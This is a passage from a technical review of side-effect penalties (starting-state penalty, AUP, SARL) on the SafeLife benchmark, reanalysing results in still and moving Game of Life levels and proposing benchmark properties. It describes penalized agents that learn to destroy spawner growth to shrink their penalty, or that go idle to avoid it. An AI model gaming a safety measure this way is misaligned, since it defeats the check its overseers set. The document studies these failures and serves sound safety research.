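Wainwright and Eckersley would reserve the calculation for testing even if it took no computing time, because an agent trained on it would fit their particular criteria without having learned to avoid side effects in general. It could protect green cells and disregard everything else, or do damage that it can repair before the end. A good test result would then show that training had worked, but it would be no evidence that a penalty designed without knowledge of the test carries over to a new kind of world.

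In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) kept the two measures separate by training on a penalty calculated at every step and reporting the score calculated after the episode. But during training they also tracked their agents' results, including side effects, on fixed test levels and kept the best versions, so the test score may still have influenced which agents they reported.

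## Whether a penalty weight chosen in a still world works in a moving one

Wainwright and Eckersley published the most direct evidence on this question with the first release of SafeLife in 2019. They trained agents in still levels and in levels with spawners, using the same penalty and a similar range of weights. They chose the starting-state penalty, the simplest available, as a baseline for others to beat, and did not expect it to do well in moving levels. The best weight for still levels was a poor one for levels with spawners, but someone who looked only at task performance and damage to green cells could have missed the first signs of this.

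### Still levels against spawner levels

The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change per update. As before, an agent lost β points for each cell that changed and regained them if the cell changed back. Cells that held the agent or its goals were exempt, so the agent was not penalized for doing its task. β rose gradually to its full value during training. Wainwright and Eckersley ran each agent ten times on each of the 100 test levels per task, stopping any run that reached 1,000 steps.

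In the table, performance is the share of the available reward that the agent earned. Green and yellow damage are the test scores for the two cell types, where 0 means no measurable effect and 1 means the pattern is gone.

| Task | β | Performance: still | Performance: spawners | Steps: still | Steps: spawners | Green damage: still | Green damage: spawners | Yellow damage: spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
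| removal | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 69 | 131 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| removal | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 87 | 988 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| removal | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 153 | 998 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| removal | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 566 | 1,001 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| removal | 2.0 | 0.53 | – | 562 | – | 0.10 | – | – |
| creation | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 499 | 867 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| creation | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 569 | 999 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
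| creation | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 773 | 996 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| creation | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 980 | 1,001 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| creation | 2.0 | 0.27 | – | 978 | – | 0.13 | – | – |

Without a penalty, agents earned the same share of the reward whether or not the level had spawners, though spawners slowed them down, especially in creation. With a penalty, they earned less in levels with spawners. Wainwright and Eckersley thought β = 1.0 gave a good trade-off in still levels for both removal and creation, although safety remained poor. At that weight, performance falls from 0.70 in still levels to 0.29 in spawner levels for removal, and from 0.42 to 0.29 for creation. At β = 1.5, agents in spawner levels earn almost nothing.

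Removal at β = 0.5 is the case that could mislead a designer into thinking the weight had carried over perfectly, because performance is 0.70 with or without spawners and green damage is almost the same. With spawners, however, the agents took 988 steps instead of 87, and yellow damage rose from the noise level of 0.09 to 0.91 as they wiped out nearly all the random growth. The green-cell safety score would not have included this damage, but according to SafeLife's release notes, the overall score introduced in version 1.2 also counts changes to spawners.

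That later score gives a rough way to ask which weight a designer would have picked. As Partnership on AI defines it, it equals

75 · (reward) + 25 · (1 − length/1000) − 200 · (side effects)

Applying it to the averages above, with green damage as the side effects, gives these results:

| β | Removal, still | Removal, spawners | Creation, still | Creation, spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 23 | −21 | −15 |
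| 0.5 | 33 | 7 | −19 | −15 |
| 1.0 | 36 | 2 | −5 | −24 |
| 1.5 | 24 | −1 | −6 | −12 |
| 2.0 | 31 | – | −5 | – |

In still levels, β = 1.0 is the best weight for removal and tied for best for creation. With spawners, removal agents do best with no penalty, and β = 1.0 is the worst of the four weights for creation. The best creation score with spawners comes from β = 1.5, at which the agent does almost nothing. Weighing reward against damage differently would change these scores, but counting the destroyed spawners would only lower the scores of the penalized removal agents.

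### What random growth does to the reward

Suppose the example region used earlier for scoring, 100 cells that are each alive 30% of the time, is empty when the level begins. Once the growth has filled it, about 30 cells differ from their starting values, and the agent has lost 30β points without doing anything. A red cell is worth one point, so at β = 1.0 the agent would have to clear 30 red cells to make up for the loss.

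After that the penalties and credits roughly balance, but only on average. If the cells change independently, the number alive changes by about √42, or 6.5, per step. At β = 1.0 the agent's reward therefore typically changes by six or seven points per step for reasons unrelated to its actions, while it is trying to learn that a red cell is worth one point. This noise is zero in a still level, and in real Game of Life growth it is probably smaller than this estimate because many cells survive from one step to the next.

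Wainwright and Eckersley describe both effects, a large loss shortly after the start and a seemingly random penalty that drowns out the reward. The early loss did extra harm because they treated successive levels as one continuing environment during training, so that an agent had a reason to finish a level and collect the rewards of the next. With spawners, the next level also begins with a burst of penalties, which an agent can avoid by staying where it is until time runs out. This may partly explain why removal agents at β = 0.5 earned as much as in still levels but used nearly all of their 1,000 steps.

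The agent can also recover the early loss by destroying the growth. Emptying the example region returns all 30β points, or 15 points at β = 0.5. Partnership on AI describes an agent that did this. It destroyed the spawners before turning to the red cells, which it failed to remove safely because it had learned in training to attend more to yellow cells than to green ones. An agent trained without a penalty ignored the yellow growth, cleared the red cells and left, so the penalty caused the side effect on the yellow cells.

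A heavier penalty should make destroying spawners even more attractive, yet at β = 1.5 yellow damage in removal levels falls back to 0.11. Green damage and performance are both 0.01, so the agents were hardly doing anything. They had probably never discovered that destroying spawners increases their reward. The penalty therefore fails at both weights, since the agent learns the wrong behaviour that the penalty favours at 0.5 and learns almost nothing at 1.5.

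Creation agents left the yellow growth alone up to β = 1.0. One possible reason is that removal agents already spend their time destroying cells, so they are more likely to discover the benefit of destroying yellow ones. The tasks also have different rewards. At β = 1.0, the penalty for damaging one bystander cell cancels the reward for removing a red cell, but it takes three damaged cells to cancel the reward for building a cell on a blue square. The same β therefore penalizes damage more heavily, relative to reward, in the removal task, even when nothing moves.

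Replacing the starting state with an inaction baseline, an option in SafeLife since version 1.1.1, might not remove the incentive to destroy the spawners. If the baseline copy of the example region draws its random numbers separately, an undisturbed region differs from the copy in 42 cells on average, while a region where the agent has killed the growth differs in only 30. Destroying the spawners therefore still reduces the penalty by 12β points. With shared random draws, an undisturbed region would match its copy exactly, and the agent would gain nothing by interfering. No published sweep of penalty weights appears to have tried an inaction baseline in SafeLife with either separate or shared draws.

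### Fragile oscillators and sturdy noise

A safe agent needs to make a finer distinction in navigation levels, where it should cross the yellow growth but keep away from the green oscillators. Reaching the exit earns one point. Wainwright and Eckersley tested much smaller penalty weights on these levels.

| β | Levels completed | Average steps | Green damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 473 | 0.62 |
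| 0.1 | 6.7% | 968 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 980 | 0.75 |

In the moving levels, a tenth of the penalty weight that suited the still levels stopped nearly all the agents from finding the exit. Green damage did not fall and may even have risen, perhaps because an agent that wanders among fragile patterns for 1,000 steps has more time to break them.

A rough calculation shows why such a small weight mattered. Agents that never finished used 1,000 steps, so an overall average of 473 means that successful runs took about 180. Wainwright and Eckersley settled on a discount factor of 0.97, at which one point 180 steps away is worth 0.97¹⁸⁰, or about 0.004 points. Changing a single cell incurs an immediate penalty of 0.1 points, more than twenty times as much. Discounting is less of a problem in the removal task, where the reward arrives cell by cell, than in navigation, where it comes only once,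 at the end.

The oscillators also make the reward fluctuate. Twenty undisturbed blinkers, with four changed cells each, lower the agent's reward by 80β points at one step and raise it by the same amount at the next. At β = 0.1, that is a swing of eight points in a level where success is worth one. The swing is regular, so an agent that knew whether the step number was odd or even could learn to disregard it, but these agents had no memory and could not know. A periodic world can be almost as confusing as a random one to an agent that sees only the present board.

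### The later sweeps

In 2020, Partnership on AI released SafeLife 1.2 with a public leaderboard, and Weights & Biases published sweeps over many penalty weights on its three tasks. All three include spawners or other random growth.

For removal, the sweep showed an abrupt threshold at about β = 0.35. Below it, the exact weight made little difference to performance or safety. Above it, performance fell quickly, and side effects dropped to near zero soon afterwards because the agents had stopped attempting the task. No intermediate weight was useful, because performance fell before safety improved. Weights & Biases concluded that training a safe agent is not, in general, a matter of finding the right balance.

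For creation, the trade-off was smoother but no more useful. Agents could get moderately high reward or low side effects, but never both, and every agent in the sweep had a negative overall score. Spawner noise can push even an idle agent's score slightly below zero, so a small negative score would mean little, but the 2019 averages give scores of −12 or worse at every weight.

In navigation, Weights & Biases also varied the discount factor, suspecting that an agent that gave more weight to future rewards might find distant exits. The change made little difference to the overall score. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects this time, but the damage remained substantial, and no agent reliably learned to walk through the yellow growth and leave the green oscillators intact.

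The poor navigation skills of the 2019 agents probably do not fully explain this. In a separate set of runs with the 1.2 code, each lasting six million steps, Weights & Biases found that navigation agents came close to solving their levels reliably. These agents still had not learned which patterns were fragile, and they caused more side effects than agents on the other two tasks.

The 1.2 weights are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. According to the release notes, the penalty no longer exempts goal cells by default, so an agent may lose β points for changes its task requires. The developers had also rewritten the training code. In 2019, removal agents with spawners still earned 70% of the reward at β = 0.5, which is above the later threshold. A weight that works in one version of a benchmark may therefore not work in another. Because the 1.2 leaderboard has no still levels,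 its sweeps do not show whether the spawners caused the abrupt threshold or still levels would have had one too.

The SafeLife levels do not force a choice between reward and safety. Partnership on AI reports that people can score in the low to mid 90s with some practice. Its *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* (2020) says the organization's agents could not come close to this standard. No later sweep appears to have repeated the test with stronger agents.

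### Repetitions with the same penalty

Two other groups compared their own methods with the starting-state penalty. Turner and colleagues set its weight at about β = 1.0, a value they took from the SafeLife 1.0 results, and did several training runs on each of several sets of levels. In still levels, the penalty kept side effects low, and lower than AUP did in two of the three tasks, but the agents earned less reward. In creation levels with spawners, the agents usually earned no reward and wandered erratically.

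Before these agents met the spawners, they had spent their first two million training steps in an easy, still version of the same levels, where the same penalty had worked at the same weight. Turner and colleagues explain that in static levels the penalty correlates strongly with the hidden test score. This is almost true by definition, because where nothing moves by itself, the agent has caused every change to a cell, directly or indirectly. Tuning β in static levels therefore cannot reveal that the penalty fails to distinguish the agent's changes from those that happen on their own.

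Miret and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.3 for all four combinations of task and surroundings. The penalty was competitive with their own method in still levels and remained roughly so in creation levels with moving surroundings. In moving removal levels, the agents never learned to finish quickly and caused few side effects, which the team took to mean that they were not doing much. But the agents may have been active, since in the 2019 results removal agents at β = 0.5 also reached the time limit with modest damage to green cells, and they had been busy eliminating yellow cells.

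### How far the evidence reaches

The spreads around the 2019 averages are large. Removal performance with spawners at β = 1.0 averages 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so some levels went well and many went badly. Even if the ten runs on each level count as only one, the average over 100 levels is uncertain by about 0.04, which is much smaller than the 0.41 gap to the still levels. The greater worry is that Wainwright and Eckersley appear to have trained only one agent for each weight, so their results don't show how much a second training run would have differed. The repeated runs by Turner and colleagues show this only for creation at one weight.

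The agent's lack of memory probably affects more than navigation. In a still level, an agent can usually treat what it sees as the starting state, except where it has made changes. In a moving level, it can't tell how a cell started, so the same board can bring different penalties. Newly grown yellow cells are an exception if the region began empty, because each one then visibly differs from the starting state. This fits what the removal agents learned to attack. An agent with memory might cope better with oscillators, but it would have the same incentive to destroy spawners.

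Agents also cause damage through clumsiness, which Wainwright and Eckersley give as one of two reasons for poor safety. The other is that the reward often favours unsafe behaviour. Burden and colleagues later found, in still creation levels, that side effects depend heavily on how capable the agent is relative to the size and complexity of its surroundings. A difference in damage between still and spawner levels may therefore be partly due to how hard each was to learn.

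A more basic limit is that Wainwright and Eckersley trained a new agent for each task, with the penalty switched on. Their experiment therefore tests whether a weight chosen in still levels also works for training in moving ones, not whether an agent that learned to be careful in a still world would stay careful in a moving one. If such an agent had stopped learning, it would receive no penalties after the move, so the noise could not confuse it.

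Miret and colleagues came closer to addressing that second question. Their method, SARL, trains a separate safety agent rewarded only for avoiding side effects. The main agent's training then includes a term equal to β times the distance between its action probabilities and the safety agent's. They used safety agents trained in still levels, without retraining, in moving levels with the opposite task. Main agents trained this way matched or beat those trained with the ordinary penalty on some measures, with β = 0.005 in every task. In moving creation levels, main agents with a freshly trained safety agent did somewhat better than those with a transferred one.

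This is weak evidence that both the weight and the learned caution succeeded. Miret and colleagues chose their weights by judging the results, and they included no agents trained without a safety measure, so the size of the reduction in side effects is unknown. The borrowed safety agent may also have had very little influence. One of the two distance measures can never exceed log 2, so with that measure and β = 0.005, the extra term adds at most 0.0035 to the quantity that training minimizes.

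None of these experiments isolates chaos, because the spawners add randomness, which fences contain in the creation and removal levels. The starting-state penalty depends only on which cells have changed, so deterministic chaos should make it just as noisy while the disorder lasts. On a board of SafeLife's size, that would usually be a few hundred steps, after which the noise would stop but many cells would still differ from their starting values. The penalty is therefore likely to obscure the reward in a chaotic world too. The agent's attacks on yellow cells may be specific to these levels, since a chaotic board has no spawner to destroy.

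### Letting the weight adjust itself

Researchers in the wider field of safe reinforcement learning now often adjust the weight during training instead of fixing it in advance. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the most widely used approach sets a limit on the expected cost, then raises the weight while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

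*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose a penalty weight for each environment by taking the value with the fewest violations that did not clearly reduce the return. The chosen weights were 0.3 in three environments, 1 in another and 10 for a simulated walking robot, although no tested value satisfied the rule in one of the first three. A good weight can therefore vary by a factor of more than 30 between environments, which makes a fixed weight awkward. However, the penalties were for violating known safety limits, and the environments differed in much more than their dynamics, so the figures are not specific evidence about side effects.

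An adjustable weight would still not fix the starting-state penalty. Suppose a designer uses still levels to set a limit of 20 changed cells. In a level where yellow growth keeps 30 cells away from their starting values, an agent that does nothing is already over the limit, so the weight keeps rising for as long as the growth survives. The agent can reduce the penalty only by killing the growth. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the limit by the amount of change that occurs without the agent, which the starting-state penalty does not separate from the change the agent causes.

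## Penalties built from learned values

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares each action with doing nothing at the same moment, and penalizes the agent for the difference in how well it could then pursue another goal. The penalty does not depend on how far the board has moved from its starting state, and an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, however much changes around it.

Turner and colleagues chose most of their SafeLife settings for AUP on one easy task with static surroundings, then used them on three other tasks, one of which had spawners. They trained new agents for each task, so this tested only the settings. But it is the closest thing to a published test of whether an impact measure tuned in a static environment works in a moving one.

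### From random frames to a penalty

In the gridworlds of 2019, AUP's auxiliary goals assigned a random reward to every state, and a program could tabulate how valuable each state was for each goal. SafeLife has far too many states for that. Turner and colleagues instead built a goal that a neural network could learn, in four stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps while the program saves images of the board. With eight training levels, that is 12,500 steps in each.
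2. A network called an autoencoder trains on shrunken greyscale versions of these images. Its first half, the encoder, reduces each image to a single number, and its second half tries to rebuild the image from that number.
3. The encoder's number becomes the reward for the auxiliary goal. Over the next million steps, another network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the discounted total of this reward that an agent could collect after taking action a in state s.
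4. The program freezes the value network and trains a new agent on the task for 3.9 million steps, with the penalty switched on.

In the last stage, the agent's reward at each step is

r(s, a) − β · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|

Suppose an agent could expect 20 points of auxiliary reward after waiting, but only 17 after deleting a green cell. At the final weight of β = 0.1, this 3-point difference becomes a penalty of 0.3 points, a tenth of the reward for filling a blue square. The weight starts at 0.001 and rises steadily, because an agent penalized heavily too early tends to learn to do nothing.

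Nobody designed the auxiliary goal with green cells in mind. A single number can record only broad differences between images, and which ones it records can vary between runs. Turner and colleagues suspect that the method works anyway because destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the loss. The scale of the auxiliary reward also varies between runs, so the same β can produce a stronger penalty in one run than in another.

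### What a moving board does to the penalty

The starting-state penalty gives an agent an incentive to kill the growth from spawners. AUP does not, because an idle agent receives no penalty for that growth. When the agent acts, both values in the formula are averages over what the spawners might do next, so much of the randomness cancels.

Turner and colleagues also prove that easily reversible actions carry small penalties, but the proof depends on the dynamics. Suppose the auxiliary reward is between 0 and 1 at every step, and the agent can travel with certainty from one state to another and back. If the longer of the two journeys takes k steps, the values of the two states differ by at most

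(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

An agent in the worse state can always travel to the better one first, so it loses at most the reward it could have collected during the k steps of the journey. With the discount factor used in these experiments, γ = 0.97, this limit is 1 for a one-step journey and about 8.8 for a ten-step journey. If the agent cannot reach the better state, the limit is 33.3, the largest possible difference between any two states.

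In a still level, an agent that moves a crate can often put it back, so the limit stays low. In a level with oscillators, the agent may also have to wait for the patterns to return to the same phase, which makes k larger. In a level with spawners, no particular board is certain to return, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A referee of the draft by Turner and colleagues raised a similar objection to an earlier theorem, noting that outside deterministic worlds its limit on the penalty for moving was at least 20 for any γ above 0.95.

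The penalty can still be small without the guarantee. In the draughty room, a goal defined over exact states failed, while one that depended only on the vase worked. The number the encoder outputs is probably more like the vase goal, since rearranging a few yellow cells hardly changes a blurred greyscale image.

The value network may help for a similar reason. On a chaotic board, a perfect predictor would predict a different future for each action, but a network that cannot follow individual cells will predict roughly the same average for every action. Some of AUP's robustness may therefore come from the network's limits, and AUP could lose that robustness with a better network. The spawner levels do not test this, because their movement comes mainly from randomness.

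AUP can also miss damage in environments that change on their own. With a discount factor of 0.97 per step, an event 100 steps ahead counts for about 5% of its full value, so a slow collapse hardly affects the penalty. An agent that freezes part of an oscillator by waiting beside it also incurs no penalty, because waiting is the baseline.

### Four tasks with one set of settings

For each task, Turner and colleagues generated four sets of eight levels. They trained five AUP agents on each of three sets and three on the fourth, for a total of 18 per task. The table compares these agents with agents trained with the same method, PPO, but no penalty.

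| Task | What moves without the agent | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | nothing | 27.8% | slightly higher |
| prune-still-easy | nothing | about 75% | about the same |
| append-still | nothing | 63% | lower |
| append-spawn | yellow growth from spawners | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks. With spawners, where the starting-state penalty had usually earned no reward, AUP earned more than the unpenalized agents.

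AUP's relative side effects were 11 percentage points higher in append-spawn, which adds spawners to append-still-easy, than in append-still-easy itself. They were 35 points higher in append-still, which adds more green cells instead, and the range across the three still tasks is 47 points. By these figures, AUP's results vary more among still tasks than between still and stochastic environments.

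The figures are less precise than they look, though. In a separate sweep over settings, Turner and colleagues ran AUP on append-still-easy again with its default settings. The side-effect score was 2.19, about 52% of the 4.25 scored without a penalty. The same task gave 28% in one experiment and 52% in another, a gap twice as large as the one between the still and spawner levels.

The discrepancy has several possible causes. According to the paper's appendix, AUP's performance seems sensitive to which levels the generator produces, and the sweep used only three sets of levels. The sweep also averaged the last 100 episodes, while the main comparison used smoothed learning curves. The paper also gives two different starting values for β in the sweep, 0.01 and 0.001.

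The result for append-spawn also changed, from 46% in the draft by Turner and colleagues, as quoted by one referee, to 39% in the final paper. The same referee noted that several of the main results overlapped widely. The experiments show that AUP did not collapse among spawners as the starting-state penalty did, but they are too noisy to show whether it did slightly better or slightly worse than in still levels.

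A simpler variant of AUP, which skipped the autoencoder and used a random weighted sum of the image's pixels as its auxiliary goal, had even less regular results. It barely changed side effects in the easy still tasks, but with spawners it matched AUP's reward and cut side effects by 48%. The paper also says, inconsistently, that this variant did "extremely poorly" with spawners. The variant used a weight of 0.001, a hundredth of AUP's final weight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoder.

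### What the spawner result depends on

AUP's agents began their training for append-spawn in still levels, as did the agents under the starting-state penalty. The starting-state penalty still failed, but AUP's agents may have learned careful habits in the still levels and kept them. No experiment trained AUP's agents in levels with spawners from the beginning.

AUP's encoder and value network were trained on both kinds of level, so the penalty had already been fitted to the yellow growth before the agent had to work in it. Only the settings came from the still task alone. Extra practice among spawners does not explain AUP's success, since its agents spent 1.9 million steps learning the task there, while the unpenalized agents spent three million.

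Episode length also complicates the comparison. With spawners, AUP's episodes were 67% as long as those of the unpenalized agents, so the AUP agents had less time to cause damage. In append-still, AUP's episodes were longer, at about 780 steps against 472. Dividing side effects by episode length gives AUP about 58% of the unpenalized agents' damage per step with spawners and 38% in append-still. By this rough measure, AUP reduced damage less with spawners than in append-still, though an agent that gets stuck adds steps without adding much damage.

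AUP may also reduce damage by helping agents learn the task. Turner and colleagues noticed that AUP agents learned faster than unpenalized ones once the penalty was switched on, and suggested that the penalty might be accidentally guiding them towards the task. Competence alone can make agents safer, since an agent that knows exactly what to do wanders less. Among the PPO agents that Burden and colleagues trained with no penalty, side effects rose as the share of available reward the agents earned went from zero to about 0.4, then fell as it rose further.

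Longer training had a similar effect. In Burden and colleagues' still creation levels, doubling PPO's training from five million steps to ten million lowered average side effects by about 26%, from 0.324 to 0.241, without an impact penalty. Training for 30 million steps brought no further improvement. AUP's reduction of about a quarter in prune-still-easy is no larger than this, but its reductions in the creation tasks are larger, so competence is less likely to explain all of them.

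Finally, the side-effect scores cover only green cells, and nobody reported whether AUP's agents left the spawners alone.

### More levels, smaller benefit

The main comparison scored agents on their training levels, but the sweep by Turner and colleagues gives some idea of how agents perform on unfamiliar ones. The sweep used only append-still-easy and varied the number of training levels from eight to an endless supply. In the endless case, every episode took place on a new level, so the scores come from levels the agent had not practised on.

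| Training levels | Side effects: no penalty | Side effects: AUP | AUP relative to no penalty | Reward: no penalty | Reward: AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 | 2.19 | 52% | 31.4 | 30.9 |
| 16 | 4.45 | 2.89 | 65% | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| 32 | 4.12 | 3.01 | 73% | 33.5 | 25.5 |
| endless | 5.04 | 3.93 | 78% | 32.1 | 26.1 |

With eight levels, AUP roughly halved side effects with almost no loss of reward. With endless new levels, it cut them by 22% and lost 19% of the reward. Variety among still levels weakened AUP more than spawners did in the main comparison, even though the physics stayed the same. Turner and colleagues did not run the sweep with spawners, so it is unclear how much of AUP's advantage in append-spawn would remain on new levels.

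They suggest that one number may not be enough to describe many different levels, which would make the auxiliary goal noisy and hard to learn. The sweep partly supports this. With endless levels, a 16-number encoder brought the reward back up to 32.0, almost the same as without a penalty, but the side-effect score was 3.95, no better than with one number. With 16 or 32 training levels, larger encoders made side effects worse. A richer description seems to have helped agents do the task but not avoid side effects.

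The sweep also shows how narrow the useful range of β was, even in the task used for tuning. These runs used eight levels:

| Final β | Side effects | Reward | Side effects per point of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 | – |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced side effects by 55% but reward by 61%, so the agents mostly became safer by doing less. At β = 5 they stopped moving. A weight of 0.1 also gave good results with spawners, which is evidence that a weight can carry over between environments. But without a sweep in append-spawn, it is unclear whether 0.1 was close to the best weight there.

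In one of the 2019 gridworlds, AUP had needed about five auxiliary goals to work well, but adding goals did not help in SafeLife. Agents with two goals performed about as well as agents with one, but using four raised the side-effect score to 3.77 and cut the reward to 9.6. With eight goals, the agents earned almost no reward. Turner and colleagues were surprised by this and had no explanation.

The result is hard to interpret, probably because these runs kept the one-number encoder. As the paper describes the procedure, this made every goal the same number or a multiple of it. Adding goals would then have added more value networks, each with its own errors, but no new information about the board. The runs therefore provide little evidence about whether a varied set of goals would make AUP more reliable across different kinds of environments.

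### Borrowing a trained safety agent

AUP reused its settings across tasks but relearned its values for each one. With SARL, Miret and colleagues reused a trained network, the safety agent that guides the main agent's training. In the basic version, the two agents learn in parallel, each on its own levels. In the transfer version, the safety agent comes from an earlier training run and stays fixed.

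The transfers from still to moving levels were a demanding test because they changed the task as well as the surroundings. Miret and colleagues call the moving levels "dynamic", meaning that their patterns change without the agent, but do not specify whether spawners or oscillators cause the change. SARL therefore transferred from still to moving surroundings, but not necessarily to ones with spawners.

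The main agents were tested every 100,000 steps on 100 levels not used for training. The results are given as curves, without a table of scores. In moving removal levels, all the SARL agents, including those with a borrowed safety agent, finished sooner and earned more than agents under the starting-state penalty. In moving creation levels, agents with a borrowed safety agent did about as well as those under the starting-state penalty.

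SARL has an advantage over the starting-state penalty in a moving world because the random changes never enter the main agent's reward. But they don't enter the reward of an agent with no safety training either, and such agents quickly finished removal levels with spawners in Wainwright and Eckersley's experiments. SARL's gains in the removal task were in speed and reward, so they are not evidence that the safety agent made the main agent more careful.

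It is also unclear what the safety agents learned. In a still level, an agent rewarded only for avoiding side effects can get a perfect score by doing nothing. A safety agent that learned this would bias any main agent towards inaction in both still and moving levels. This bias would transfer easily, but it would not help the main agent distinguish fragile patterns from robust ones.

A safety agent trained in moving levels could learn to destroy whatever causes the movement, if its reward penalized every departure from the starting state. Borrowing a safety agent from a still level might avoid this. Fresh safety agents gave better results in moving creation levels, but Miret and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 with fresh agents and 0.005 with borrowed ones, so the difference in results may be due to the weights.

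For each method, the published curves show the version with the shortest episodes on the test levels. The side-effect scores therefore come from the fastest agents, which may not have caused the fewest side effects.

### Later work on SafeLife

No independent replication of AUP's or SARL's SafeLife results appears to have been published. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the AUP work again, with the same one-number encoder. One referee of the original draft by Turner and colleagues recommended treating it as a proof of concept, not a thorough comparison with other methods. The referee also suggested testing AUP against a reachability penalty, but that does not seem to have been done.

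The leaderboard version of SafeLife would be a harder test than the original experiments because all its tasks include moving patterns and, according to Partnership on AI, agents see each training level only once. Weights & Biases listed generalization across tasks and penalties such as AUP and relative reachability among the next steps for researchers. However, no AUP score under the leaderboard's rules appears to exist.

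Nobody seems to have published AUP results for two kinds of SafeLife level that are especially relevant to environments that change on their own. The first is removal levels with spawners, where the starting-state penalty led agents to wipe out the yellow growth. The second is navigation levels, which Turner and colleagues named as a challenge for future work. Without navigation results, there is no evidence of how well AUP's learned values work with SafeLife's oscillators.

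A later approach relies on the agent's confidence instead of an impact measure. *How Sure to Be Safe?* found that the size of side effects depends on task difficulty in both SafeLife and a second environment, Vase World. It gave existing agents a safety policy that takes over when their confidence falls below a threshold, which improved the available trade-offs between performance and safety. The method could help when an agent moves from still surroundings to moving ones, if its confidence drops before it does damage. But an agent that mistakes a fragile oscillator for something familiar might remain confident while breaking it.

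## Which environment properties a safety benchmark should vary

When a penalty fails in one of SafeLife's navigation levels, the cause could be the oscillators, the random growth or the change of task. A benchmark could tell these apart by varying one property of the environment at a time. Six properties seem most likely to matter to an impact measure:

- whether a disturbance heals, persists or spreads;
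- how much the world moves without the agent;
- whether that movement is random;
- how long harm takes to appear;
- how densely fragile things surround the task;
- how far the agent can control the world at all.

A designer can measure all six before switching on any penalty.

### Disturbance and movement

A damage-spreading test that uses one of the agent's actions instead of a flipped cell shows whether the action's effects vanish, stay local or spread. Repeating the test from many positions gives the share of actions with each outcome. Stauffer sorted whole rules into these three groups. For a safety benchmark, it is better to test individual levels, using actions the agent can take in places it is likely to visit, because even a single pattern can respond differently to different changes. A block of four cells, for example, recovers from one kind of single-cell change but is destroyed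 by another.

Whether a board changes on its own is a separate property from how it reacts to a disturbance, as two simple rules show. Under the first, no cell ever changes. Under the second, every cell flips at every step, so the board alternates between a pattern and its inverse. Under either rule, if someone flips one cell in a copy of the board, the copy keeps differing from the original in exactly that cell. Both boards react to the disturbance in the same way, but a starting-state penalty works only under the first rule.

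To measure movement, the designer runs the level without the agent and records the share of cells that change at each step and the share that differ from the start. With twenty blinkers on SafeLife's 26 by 26 board, about 12% of cells change at each step, and an average of 6% differ from the start. An agent under a starting-state penalty has to learn to disregard that 6%.

When an environment keeps running while the agent thinks, how much it changes between decisions also depends on how fast the agent thinks. *ARE* (2025) contrasts two benchmarks for language-model agents. In VendingBench, time advances only when the agent acts, and new events such as customers' purchases arrive together each simulated morning. In Gaia2, which simulates the apps on a phone, the clock keeps running while the model thinks. In *Gaia2* (2026), Froger, Andrews and colleagues stopped the clock during thinking,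 and GPT-5's success rate on time-sensitive tasks at its high reasoning setting rose from 0% to 34.4%. A benchmark should therefore report how much the environment changes per decision as well as per unit of time.

### Randomness and delay

Two short tests separate randomness from chaos. If the designer runs a level twice from the same start with different random seeds, any difference comes from randomness. If both runs use the same seed but one starts with a single cell changed, any difference comes from sensitivity to the starting state. A deterministic chaotic level would show no difference in the first test and a large one in the second. SafeLife's benchmark has no levels designed to be both deterministic and chaotic, because it relies on spawners for lasting disorder. A fuller set would include deterministic and random levels, with some of each type where disturbances spread and some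 where they don't.

The amount of randomness matters too. On a subset of Gaia2's tasks, Froger and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at four noise levels. It scored 31.2% with no noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the default setting and 8.1% at the highest. Testing only a little noise would have made noise look harmless. Their noise combines failing tools with irrelevant events such as spam, so the scores don't show which of the two caused the drop.

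The delay before harm occurs is easy to control in the Game of Life, where an effect travels at most one cell per step. Placing fragile patterns 50 cells from where the agent works delays any harm to them by at least 50 steps, though this would need a larger board than SafeLife's. The actual delay can be measured as the time until those patterns first differ from an undisturbed copy. Some delays should be longer than the penalty's time horizon, and some harm should appear only after the agent has finished. Current agent benchmarks test delayed harm poorly. For example, Chen and colleagues check for harm in the files an agent leaves behind, which could miss a script that deletes something when it next runs.

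*LatentRiskBench* (2026) addresses a related problem in business software. It uses sequences of actions in which the last one looks harmless by itself and is risky only because of the state of the environment. This tests whether an evaluator tracks the state, which is different from varying how long the harm takes to appear.

### Fragile surroundings

SafeLife's level generator already has one setting for the density of patterns and another, called temperature, for whether they are small and separate or large and sprawling. Wainwright and Eckersley note that patterns are much harder to change in isolation when they are close together. It is better to measure the share of cells near the task that belong to patterns which do not recover in the damage-spreading test, because a count of living cells would treat sturdy yellow growth and fragile green oscillators alike.

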